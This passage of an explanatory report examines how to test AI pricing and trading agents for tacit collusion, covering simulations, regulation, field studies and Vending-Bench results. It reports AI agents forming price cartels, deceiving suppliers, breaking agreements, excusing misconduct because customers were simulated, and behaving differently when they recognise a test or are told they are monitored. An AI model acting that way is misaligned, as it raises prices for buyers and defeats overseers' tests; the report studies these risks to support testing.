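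### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders can collude without communicating by trading less than they would under competition. Suppose a share trades at $100, but two traders have worked out that it is worth $103. Every share they buy raises the price that both pay by $0.05. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given the other's order, both buy 20 shares, the price reaches $102 and each earns $20. If both buy only 15, the price reaches $101.50 and each earns $22.50. The price is then less accurate for everyone else, because it is $1.50 below the true value instead of $1.00. However, either trader could earn about $25 by cheating and buying 22 shares while the other buys 15.

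Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more realistic market with Q-learning traders. A new asset arrives each period, and the agents know its value before they trade. Noise traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total. Another group of investors responds to the price but ignores news about the asset's value. Across a wide range of markets, the agents learned without communicating to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than the one-period Nash profit.

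The July 2025 version of the paper identifies two mechanisms. One is a price trigger like Green and Porter's. The agents trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately towards the asset's value. A larger move suggests that somebody traded too much, so they all trade aggressively for a while. This works only if the agents can infer from prices what their rivals did. In the two-trader example, buying 22 shares instead of 15 moves the price by $0.35, which nobody would notice if random orders often move it by $1. The mechanism therefore appears when there is little noise and many investors ignore news. Without enough of those investors, even competing agents must trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, so agents can infer too little about their rivals from the price.

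The other mechanism is a learning bias, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a cautious order always earns 22, while an aggressive one either loses 15 or earns 65 with equal chance, for an average of 25. An agent starts with correct scores of 22 and 25, and each result moves that order's score a tenth of the way towards the result (ignoring future profit). After one loss, the aggressive order's score falls to 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15, or 21. The agent now usually chooses the cautious order and rarely tries the other again, so the low score persists. If the first result had been a gain, the score would have risen to 29, and the agent would have kept using the aggressive order until later results corrected the score. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. When every agent becomes too cautious, they all earn more.

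Over-pruning replaced price-trigger collusion where there was too much noise, or too few news-insensitive investors, for a price trigger to work. Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and markets less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. A tester can tell them apart by reducing noise, which strengthens price-trigger collusion but weakens over-pruning, or by making the agents more patient, which strengthens only price-trigger collusion. A retaliation probe alone could miss over-pruning, because over-pruning doesn't depend on threats.

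The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while the agents in Dou and colleagues' paper have no agreement or intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, and Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. But using a different word doesn't make the prices more accurate. A more important limit for testers is that the experiments used Q-learning, so they don't show whether language-model traders would hold back for the same reasons.

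### What financial rules already require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms in the EU to test trading algorithms before launching them. Shops generally face no such requirement for pricing agents.

| Duty | What the firm must do | Must other traders react to the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch or a substantial update | Ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and works in stressed markets | No |
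| Separate test environment | Run these tests away from live systems, in its own environment or one from a trading venue or vendor | No |
| Conformance tests | Check that the algorithm works with the venue's order matching and data feeds | No |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits in advance on instruments, orders, positions and venues | They do, but customers and competitors are already exposed |
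| Annual stress tests | Run twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | No |

Someone designated by a senior manager must approve each launch, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once. These duties help guard against faulty software, but they mostly concern one firm's system. The ban on contributing to disorderly trading comes closest to a market test, since an algorithm can only contribute to disorder in a market with other traders. But a firm can check its compliance without simulating how those traders would respond, and none of the required tests covers tacit collusion.

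Testing agents one at a time can also miss the risk of a crash. Suppose ten firms each have an agent that sells a block of shares once the price has fallen by 2 per cent, and each block lowers the price by about another 1 per cent. An agent tested alone turns a 2 per cent fall into one of about 3 per cent, so no firm finds anything alarming. Together, the ten agents turn the same 2 per cent fall into one of about 12 per cent.

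Testing practice appears to vary even within the existing rules. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some test algorithms against past periods of market stress, some against invented scenarios and some against both. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few scenarios. Some also left most questions of market conduct to post-trade surveillance, when any harm has already occurred. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used formal attestations with two firms to make sure they improved.

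ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, followed with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which draws on a review of order controls prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. The non-binding briefing recommends that firms consider a new test after retraining or modifying a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains responsible for it. The briefing also notes that the AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. It would support retesting an agent whose language model has changed, but it doesn't recommend testing that agent among other firms' agents.

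### Simulators that react

Whether a simulation can reveal these harms depends largely on how its other traders respond to the candidate's orders.

| Simulator | How other traders respond | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past orders | They don't | Software faults and behaviour in past crashes |
| Replay with a price-impact formula | Prices move after the candidate trades, but nobody changes strategy | The cost of large orders |
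| Traders with fixed rules | They respond to the order book in a set way | Spreads, spoofing and chain reactions |
| Learning or language-model traders | They can also change strategy | Collusion, as well as the harms above |

A replay can make a manipulative agent look harmless. Spoofing is profitable only if other traders react to the false orders. Recorded traders can't react, so a tester who looks only at profit and prices will miss the spoofing. A replay also can't show the ten selling agents triggering each other's sales, because their sales don't lower the recorded price.

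Struski and colleagues have released a reactive simulator for double auctions. It picks one agent at random for each turn, shows it the current best offers and the history, and completes a trade as soon as a bid and an ask meet. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, agents place their offers once per round and can react only in the next. Neither design models reaction speed, so a simulator for testing fast trading programs also has to give each trader a realistic delay between seeing a change and responding to it. Without these delays, the program will never face the races that occur in a real order book.

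A tester can check a simulator's reactivity by running it twice from the same random seed and adding one large order to the second run. If the other traders place exactly the same orders both times, the simulator is no more reactive than a replay. If the simulated traders are language models, they may respond differently even with the same seed, so the tester needs perhaps 20 runs of each version and should check whether the average response to the large order is bigger than the ordinary variation between runs.

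## From the simulated market to the real one

If Alder's agent passes the test by failing no more than three of the 153 runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 5 per cent of further runs in the same simulation. That confidence doesn't extend to the town where Alder sells kettles, and extra runs wouldn't change that. Real customers and costs are more complicated than the simulated ones, the other shops in town aren't the ones in the opponent pool, and the agent may have recognised the test and priced differently because of it.

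A failure is also specific to the simulation, but it is usually more informative to a firm than a pass. It shows that the agent will keep prices high in at least one plausible market, and the developer can study the run to find out why.

### Situations the test never produced

Hartline and colleagues argue for auditing real sales instead of running agents on simulated inputs. A pricing agent takes in so much changing information that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the inputs it receives in use may be unlike any they imagined. The paper quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A developer could also hide bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

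A test in a simulated market can't guarantee that an agent will behave well in the real one. An agent might, for example, raise its price whenever a rival runs out of stock and keep it high after the rival restocks. If no simulated shop ever runs out of stock, the test won't reveal this behaviour, whether it has 153 runs or 15,000.

An experiment with a real shop shows that a simulation can leave out something important. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business in which other AI programs played the customers. Anthropic then had its model Claude run a small shop with human customers, and the results were worse. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson, in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, attributes this mainly to people being able to talk to the agent, which led to situations the simulation had never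 produced.

But Dijkstra also acknowledged that tests find faults, and finding one before launch protects customers from it. A test can also compare agents. If simulated customers are less loyal than real ones, the error affects every agent, so one that charges 20 per cent more than another in the simulation is probably still the worse choice for buyers. The comparison is less reliable when agents react differently to the simulation's errors. For instance, Lee's Gemini and Claude agents were about equally collusive when competing against copies of themselves, but differed widely when competing against DeepSeek.

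After launch, a firm can add Hartline and colleagues' audit, which covers the situations that really occurred.

### Unfamiliar rivals

Agents that collude with the rival they trained with may not collude with a new one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn took Q-learning agents that had trained in separate pairs and matched them with new rivals. Collusion broke down because each agent had learned a strategy that suited only its original rival. A test that trains agents together can therefore overstate the risk of collusion in a market where they will face rivals they did not train with.

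The end of collusion doesn't always help buyers, though. Cahyono ran five two-firm markets with GPT-6-Luna agents for 30 periods, and three became collusive. Cahyono then continued each of these three for ten more periods, in three versions. Over the 30 combined periods in each version, prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 when both firms were kept, in 9 when one was replaced by a new agent, and in 1 when both were replaced. But the new agents opened above the monopoly price, near the highest price they were shown, so collusion ended because prices went up. A tester who checked only whether collusion survived would have missed the price increase.

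### Petrol stations in Germany

Field studies can show whether patterns from simulations also appear in real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, give more detail in a shorter article with the same title (2023).

Stations don't announce when they buy pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

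Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect demand to grow. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt, because a brand may help its stations pay for software for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had.

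If the software had only become better at estimating demand, a station with no competitors should have gained too, so the results fit weaker competition better. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A retaliation probe tests for this kind of response, although a station that competes hard will also match a cut.

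The researchers never saw the pricing software, so the study can't show how it reached higher prices. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. The software predates language-model pricing agents, so the study doesn't show how those agents would price petrol.

### Apartment rents in the United States

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) identifies which product each landlord used from old surveys, press releases and social media, and combines these adoption records with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The two main products were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. Neither is quite a pricing agent in the sense used here, because both only recommend rents to building managers, who reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of RealPage's recommendations.

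In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the pricing software charged lower rents than comparable buildings without it and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer. This shows that the software responded faster to the market, which can help tenants in downturns.

The other effect was that adopters charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where more of their neighbours used the same product. Neighbours' use of the other product made no significant difference. The screen in Harrington's *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024) would flag this pattern, but Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that higher costs in the same neighbourhoods could also produce it.

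They therefore estimated how renters choose apartments and compared the theory that landlords using the same product maximised their joint profit with the theory that each maximised its own. The two theories imply different costs for the landlords, and under the right one, those costs shouldn't move with factors that affect only markups. For both products before the acquisition, the joint-profit theory fit the data better. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products.

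Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the average rent of adopters' apartments in 2019. They put the total for 4.2 million apartments at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying the rounded figures gives about $1.3 billion.

It is still unclear whether pooled data could have raised rents without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are investigating this in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. A PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggests that the $25 is small because a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive one. The two buildings therefore compete less to begin with and gain less from coordinating. In the standard test market, by contrast, any shop can serve every customer.

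| Part of a market test | Petrol stations | Apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Markets where all rivals use pricing software | Supported: margins rose only if every local station adopted | Supported for users of the same product |
| Retaliation probe | Partly supported: adopters matched price cuts faster | Yearly data are too coarse to tell |
| Demand shocks | Not compared across booms and recessions | Supported: the software's effect on rents changed direction over the business cycle |
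| Competitive benchmark | Not measured directly | Depends on estimated demand |
| Behaviour of language models | Not studied | Not studied |

Neither study can confirm the size of a collusion index from a simulation. But they do justify testing an agent against copies of itself and against other pricing software, because the largest effects appeared where competitors had also adopted such software.

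### When an agent recognises a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. According to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect of recognition on behaviour varies in size and direction across models, and some experiments found little or no effect.

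Awareness of being in a simulation can make an agent running a simulated business more or less willing to collude. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a competition in which agents run rival vending machines and can email each other. Claude Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. In one case it reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. In another it declined to collude because it thought collusion was probably against the rules.

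Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also excused misconduct more often than earlier models, sometimes on the grounds that its customers were simulated. By September, the three newer models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) didn't collude, though all three deceived suppliers.

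These results mostly concern deals made by email, and none of the comparisons isolated the effect of the agent recognising the simulation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* includes a more direct experiment on prices, with a small DeepSeek model in the standard two-firm market. Telling the agents that their behaviour would be monitored lowered the collusion index from 0.44 to 0.28, while telling them only that their thoughts would be monitored left it at 0.44. An agent that thinks a market test is an inspection might therefore set lower prices than it would in real use. However, the results varied widely within each condition, and larger models may react differently.

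A tester can check for the problem by running two versions of the same market, one with obviously artificial details and one with the deployer's real products, costs and sales records. If prices differ between them, the tester should give more weight to the realistic version and shouldn't be reassured by a pass in the artificial one.

### Fitting the simulation to the deployer

The deployer's own records can make the simulated customers more realistic. The most important things to get right are how many customers a shop loses when it alone raises its price, and how many the market loses when every shop raises its price.

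*The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (CEA, 2024), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes two demand figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If one building raises its rent by 1 per cent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 per cent. If all buildings do, total demand falls by 1.93 per cent. In the four-shop kettle market at the Nash price, the corresponding falls are 4.0 per cent and 0.09 per cent. The second is so small because hardly anyone decides against buying a kettle when all the shops raise their prices by 1 per cent.

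This difference greatly affects the benchmarks. The table shows the logit formula fitted to the rental figures, assuming four identical buildings that charged competitive rents when the data were collected.

| | Kettle market | Fitted rental market |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price above Nash price | 54% | 13% |
| Gain in profit from full collusion | 147% | 18% |
| Price index when prices are 6% above Nash | 0.11 | 0.46 |

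Agents can gain much more by colluding in the kettle market than in the rental market. A pass limit of 6 per cent above the Nash price was strict for kettles, but in the rental market it would let landlords raise rents nearly halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. An equally strict limit for rents would be about 1.4 per cent.

A limit on price increases can miss a large rise in margins. Suppose a litre of petrol sells for 1.40 and the station's margin is 0.08. If the margin rises by 40 per cent, the price rises by only 0.032, or 2.3 per cent, and the agent passes easily. A tester who moves to a new market should therefore reset the limit as a share of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and check how large a margin increase it allows.

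Past sales provide little evidence about demand at prices the shop has never charged. An agent that ran a café in Stockholm made a related mistake when it concluded that the opening hours were ideal because the café had made no sales outside them (Petersson, 2026, in *Vending-Bench*). To provide evidence about other prices, a shop can make small random price changes for a few months before the tester estimates demand. Random changes also help the tester separate the effect of price from that of busy weeks, when a manager may charge more because demand is already high.

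### Recorded conditions with rivals that react

A tester can take costs, holidays and weather from the deployer's records, but can replace the recorded rivals with simulated ones that respond to the candidate. For a rival like Birch, the tester estimates from past prices how often it matches a price cut, how long it waits and when it raises its price again. The tester should fit the simulated Birch to the earlier weeks of the record and check it against the later ones. If the real Birch matched 70 per cent of the cuts in the later weeks and the simulated one matches 20 per cent, the simulation needs more work.

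Even an accurate model of Birch's past pricing may be a poor guide to its future pricing if a manager set the old prices and Birch is about to buy its own pricing agent. The petrol results suggest that this change can matter a great deal, so the tester needs runs with a rival priced by a manager and runs with a rival priced by an agent.

Petersson proposes starting a simulation from a real agent's history. Andon Labs copies the agent and its records at a chosen moment, then simulates everything afterwards. It used this method on a radio station run by an AI agent, repeating one harmful listener request 25 times for each of several models. Petersson says the agents showed much less sign of noticing the simulation, especially in the first few turns. This suits a six-period retaliation probe well, but a 200-period run gives the agent far longer to notice that its customers have become artificial.

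### Measuring the remaining difference

No simulation will match a market exactly. *The reality gap*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, makes this point about sandboxes (closed test environments) and argues that companies and regulators should measure the difference instead of demanding a perfect copy. Its example is an online marketplace that may rank its own products above other sellers'. Analysts estimate how much each factor, such as price or seller reputation, helps predict a product's rank in the live system and in the sandbox. If the marketplace's ownership of a product has an importance of 0.35 in the live system but only 0.05 in the sandbox, the sandbox is probably missing the behaviour under investigation.

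The same comparison could work for a pricing agent, using its price instead of a product's rank. The factors might include the shop's costs, its stock, the day of the week and each rival's last price. If rivals' prices strongly affect the agent's price after deployment but barely affect it in the simulation, the test probably understated how much the shops influence each other.

Similar scores don't prove that the simulation is accurate. An importance score may not distinguish an agent that undercuts a rival's high price from one that raises its own price in response, so the tester should also compare the direction of the response. The scores can't cover a price war that hasn't happened in either the simulation or the real market. The comparison also needs live data, so a firm launching its first agent can make it only after a trial has begun.

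### A staged launch

A firm can limit the harm from an inaccurate test by launching in a few towns first, but an early trial may make the agent look safer than it is. In the German data, margins didn't rise in small markets where only some stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The first chain to launch an agent could therefore see normal prices for months, until its competitor buys one too. A trial in a town with no competitor would be even less useful for detecting collusion.

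The chain should start in towns where it has close rivals, including, if possible, some where those rivals already use pricing software. If a rival adopts such software later, the chain should treat that as the start of a new trial. The length of the trial also matters. According to econlife's (2020) summary of an early draft of the petrol study, the researchers thought the software took about a year to learn its collusive tactics. Language models may settle much sooner, but a three-month trial could still miss a slow rise in prices. A trial run during a recession may also make the agent look better than it is, since the rental software lowered rents in one recession and raised them in the recovery that followed.

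### Comparing live prices with the forecast

Before launch, the tester should write down the prices that the simulation predicts for a range of cost and demand levels. After launch, the firm enters the actual costs each week and compares the market price with the forecast.

Suppose the live price normally differs from the forecast by about 0.05 each week, but then starts to rise by 0.002 a week. After a month the rise has added only 0.008, too little to notice. By the end of the year, the average price over the last 13 weeks is about 0.09 above the forecast. If the weekly errors are independent, a 13-week average normally has an error of only about 0.014, so the rise is obvious. The firm should set its alarm on such averages as well as on single weeks.

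A second check distinguishes a change in the agent from a flaw in the simulated market. Each week, the firm gives the saved, tested version of the agent the same market history that the live agent received, and compares its prices with those actually charged. A language model's answers can vary even when the input is the same, so the comparison should use perhaps 20 answers from the saved version. If its prices no longer match the live ones, someone may have changed the configuration, and the agent needs a new test. If they match but the market price is above the forecast, the simulation probably has the wrong customers or rivals.

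An alarm is a reason to investigate, because an event the forecast left out, such as a rival closing down, can also raise prices. The firm can compare the town with similar ones where it hasn't launched the agent. If prices have risen in those towns too, the agent is less likely to be the cause. If they have risen only where the agent is in use, the firm can go back to its old pricing method while it investigates.

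### What would validate a test

A test is useful if the agents it ranks as worse go on to raise margins more in real markets, even if it doesn't predict the exact increase. A simulation that overstated every agent's effect by 50% could still help a firm choose between agents, although the tester would have to adjust the pass limit.

Suppose a tester ranks five agents before launch, then ranks them again by their effects on margins a year later. If the test had no predictive value, the two rankings would match exactly 1 time in 120. They would either match exactly or differ by a single swap between neighbours 5 times in 120, or about 4 per cent. A result that close would be fairly good evidence for the test. With only three agents, the rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six.

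The test should measure the change in average margin across all the sellers in a town, compared with similar towns that didn't get the agent. The deploying shop's own margin isn't enough, because an agent that leads price increases can earn less than its rivals. Agents should also be assigned to towns at random, because managers may otherwise put the most ambitious agent where they already expect margins to grow. A software supplier could do this by drawing lots for which towns receive an update first.

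A trial needs fewer towns to detect a large effect than a small one. If the standard deviation of margin changes across towns is 10 per cent, a trial with about eight towns using the agent and eight without it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent rise in margins. Detecting a 5 per cent rise with the same probability would take about 63 towns in each group.

Launching only agents that passed makes the simulation harder to validate, because their scores will be close together and the worst agents will be missing. Launching a failed agent to complete the ranking would expose customers to its mistakes. It would be better to test agents that firms already use. A tester could obtain their saved configurations, run them through the simulation without seeing the firms' results, and then compare the simulated ranking with the firms' margins since adoption. The comparison could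 also show which simulated opponents improve the prediction of real margins and are therefore worth including. No such comparison seems to have been published for language-model pricing agents.

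## Who should run the tests

Whoever runs a market test needs access to the agent's prompt, a rough idea of what the products cost, a motive to find problems, and the power to stop a launch. No organisation is strong on all four.

| | Access to the agent | Knowledge of the market | Incentive to find fault | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full for its own model or tool, but often none for customers' prompts | Little | Mixed: scandals hurt it, but customers want agents that earn more | Can retrain the model or cut off a customer |
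| Deployer | Full for the prompt, data and settings | Knows its own costs and sales, but not its rivals' | Weak, because high prices are profitable | Can decline to launch |
| Marketplace or independent tester | Whatever the firm hands over | A marketplace sees every sale; a tester sees little | Depends on who pays | A marketplace can bar an agent; a tester can only publish |
| Competition authority | None until it asks or compels | Can collect data from every firm | Strong | Strong if a firm broke the law, otherwise usually weak |

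### Developers

A developer can fix a problem once for all its customers. If a model sets prices near the monopoly level with most sensible prompts and the developer doesn't catch it, thousands of shops would each have to discover this separately, and few of them could retrain the model.

Some developers already run or cite market simulations, but they don't use them to approve pricing agents. The best known is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which scores a model on its bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. In the arena version, rival models can email each other. Andon Labs has tested Claude models as an outside evaluator since at least Claude Opus 4.6, according to a page titled *Andon Labs*, which contains notes on Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports published with new models).

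In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street, where all three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to penalise it, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), but management never intervened.

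A broken agreement is weak evidence that buyers pay a competitive price. Sol's first price cut broke an agreement but saved buyers one cent, and the new price was still 43 per cent above the wholesale cost.

The results also change quickly between models. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it played only four arena games. If both models had the same tendency to collude, a difference this large would occur about one time in 200, so the improvement is probably real, though the rivals had changed too. Still, four games without collusion are too few to rule out that Opus 5.5 would join a cartel in half of all games.

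Vending-Bench would need some changes to serve as a market test. It ranks models by how much money they make and sets no limit on prices, so a successful cartel improves a model's score. In the arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, a threat few real businesses would make. Adding a benchmark for competitive prices looks feasible, because a tester could calculate them from the price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales that the simulator gives each product. The tester could then run the arena without the threat.

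Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a simpler market. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price of 10, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

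Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The first clearly is, but the second is harder to judge because sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely. If every agent charged 10.01, buyers would have no reason to complain. Anthropic's post gives neither the prices nor a competitive benchmark, so nobody can calculate a collusion index from it.

The post is more informative about agents that share a model. When 30 such agents started a software project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports that companies told Japan's competition authority that parallel conduct by pricing algorithms was "somewhat unrealistic" because firms differ in their data and culture. Anthropic's result weakens that argument for shops that use the same model with similar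 prompts, although Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more. Similarity doesn't always help agents collude. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or cheat, Anthropic's agents all cheated at the same time and lost out as a result.

The main objection to relying on developers is that they would be judging their own products, and their customers prefer profitable agents. They also choose which results to publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results, but a developer with worse results could withhold them. A developer that never sees its customers' prompts also can't test the agents those customers build.

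### Deployers

The deployer chooses the agent's prompt, price history and memory, and it knows its own costs. It can therefore test the agent that will set prices, in a market that resembles its own. It also decides whether to launch the agent.

However, the deployer profits if the agent keeps prices high. In the four-shop kettle market, full collusion raises each shop's profit by 147 per cent. A shop that leads prices up may gain less than its rivals but can still earn more than under competition.

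A market test can even help a firm find a collusive prompt. A manager who tries 50 prompts will see which ones lead to high prices and high profits, and can launch the most profitable one that passes. If all four shops priced 6 per cent above the Nash price, the limit suggested earlier, each would earn about 23 per cent more than under competition. The deployer should therefore record every configuration it tries, with the results, so that an auditor can see whether it repeatedly chose the prompt with the highest prices.

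### Marketplaces and independent testers

An online marketplace sees what every seller charges and sells. It can require a test before a seller connects an agent, and it can disconnect the agent later without proving that anyone broke the law. For shops that sell mainly through one marketplace, disconnection may be the quickest way to stop a harmful agent.

But the marketplace may earn more when sellers charge more. In the kettle market, sellers' combined revenue is about 20 per cent higher at the monopoly price than at the Nash price, despite the lost customers. A marketplace that takes a fixed percentage of sales would also collect about 20 per cent more, at least until buyers moved to a competing site. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has noted that marketplaces also increasingly offer pricing tools to their sellers. Some marketplaces would therefore be testing their own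 software.

An independent tester can compare several vendors' agents under the same conditions and has no pricing tool of its own to sell. Its independence still depends on its other business. *Project Vend* (Willison) notes that Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on the real shop that Claude ran. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Pion, a platform for autonomous companies that Andon Labs also runs. Neither connection shows that Andon Labs' results are biased, and it has published plenty of unfavorable findings about Claude. But a tester that needs repeat business from developers has a reason to soften its findings. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an authority or marketplace could choose the tester.

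### Competition authorities

An authority doesn't profit from high prices, and it can collect evidence from every firm in a market. The OECD describes methods that the CMA set out in 2021. If the CMA had access to a firm's system, it could run the algorithm, read its code or examine its inputs and outputs. Otherwise, it could collect prices from websites or recruit consumers as mystery shoppers.

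How much a tester can learn depends heavily on its access to the system. When Italy's competition authority examined how Amazon's algorithm chose which seller's offer to feature, it had no access to the internal system and could only feed the algorithm controlled inputs and watch the responses. The OECD warns that this method may not capture how the algorithm works overall or how it will behave after further learning.

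Several competition authorities have built technical teams, including the CMA in 2019, France's authority in 2020 and Canada's in 2021, but they couldn't test every shop's agent each time someone edited a prompt.

Their legal powers are also patchy. The OECD found that, as of July 2025, G7 countries rarely had rules that dealt with algorithmic pricing before it caused harm. Authorities had mostly published studies and guidance and opened a few cases. The table includes some later measures.

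| Measure | What it does | Why it falls short of a market test |
|---|---|---|
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Lets the CMA order a firm with "strategic market status" to perform a specified demonstration or test | Reaches only a few very large digital firms, and leaves the choice of test to the CMA |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Let firms try AI systems under supervision | Voluntary, with no set method for testing prices |
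| Consent decree with the landlord Cortland, filed in January 2025 | Bars Cortland from using competitors' sensitive data in pricing models, and from using outside pricing software without a court-appointed monitor | Controls data and software, not the resulting rents |
| US settlement with RealPage, proposed in November 2025 | Stops RealPage from using landlords' current private data to recommend rents to their competitors; it may train models on private data at least 12 months old | Controls data, not the resulting rents |
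| California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026 | Bans shared pricing algorithms that are part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing others to adopt their prices | Needs an agreement or coercion |
| New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025 | Stops landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates data from several landlords | Bans a method, and only for housing |
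| Singapore's toolkit for AI and competition | Helps firms check their own systems | Voluntary self-assessment |
| India's guidance on self-audits, from a 2025 study by its competition commission | Encourages firms to review their own algorithms | Voluntary self-assessment |

None of these measures requires a market test. The UK power comes closest, because the CMA could specify one. For example, it could order a large marketplace to run its own repricing tool against copies of that tool. The CMA couldn't use this power on Alder or Birch.

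California's law on common pricing algorithms would probably not apply to two shops that use the same language-model tool if their agents simply learned to keep prices high. The tool may fit the law's definition, which includes software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. But the law also requires that the shops made an agreement or that somebody coerced them.

### When a failed agent hasn't broken the law

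An agent can fail a market test in two legally distinct ways. If it emails a rival to propose a minimum price, as Sol did, a firm that launches it risks an ordinary price-fixing case. If it only watches posted prices and keeps its own prices high, the firm is generally within the law, as the OECD notes.

In the second case, failing a test must have consequences that don't depend on a finding of guilt. A developer can withdraw a setting, and a marketplace can refuse to connect the agent. A supplier can promise customers in its contract that the tool has passed, which would give them a claim if it hadn't.

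Some authorities can also intervene in a market where nobody has broken the law. The CMA can impose remedies if a market investigation finds that features of the market harm competition, and Germany's competition authority gained a similar power in 2023. These tools suit tacit collusion well, but they require a long inquiry into a real market. A failed test in a simulated market could help an authority decide where to look, but it could not replace that inquiry.

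Failing a test also changes what the firm knows. The OECD describes an EU case about E-Turas, a shared booking system that capped the discounts travel agencies could offer. The court held that agencies aware of the practice could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or gave other evidence, such as systematically offering larger discounts. A test report could make firms similarly aware. If a supplier tells four shops that its tool will hold their prices near the monopoly level and all four keep using it, a court might not treat their conduct as independent. That would go further than the E-Turas ruling, which concerned a restriction that the system's operator had announced to the agencies.

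The legal risk could discourage testing. If a failed test may become evidence against a firm and not testing carries no such risk, a cautious lawyer will advise the firm not to test. A law could address this by making the test compulsory for widely used tools. It could also stop courts from treating a failed test as evidence of intent if the firm reported it, but this protection should not apply if the firm launched the failed version anyway.

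### Should a pass protect the firm?

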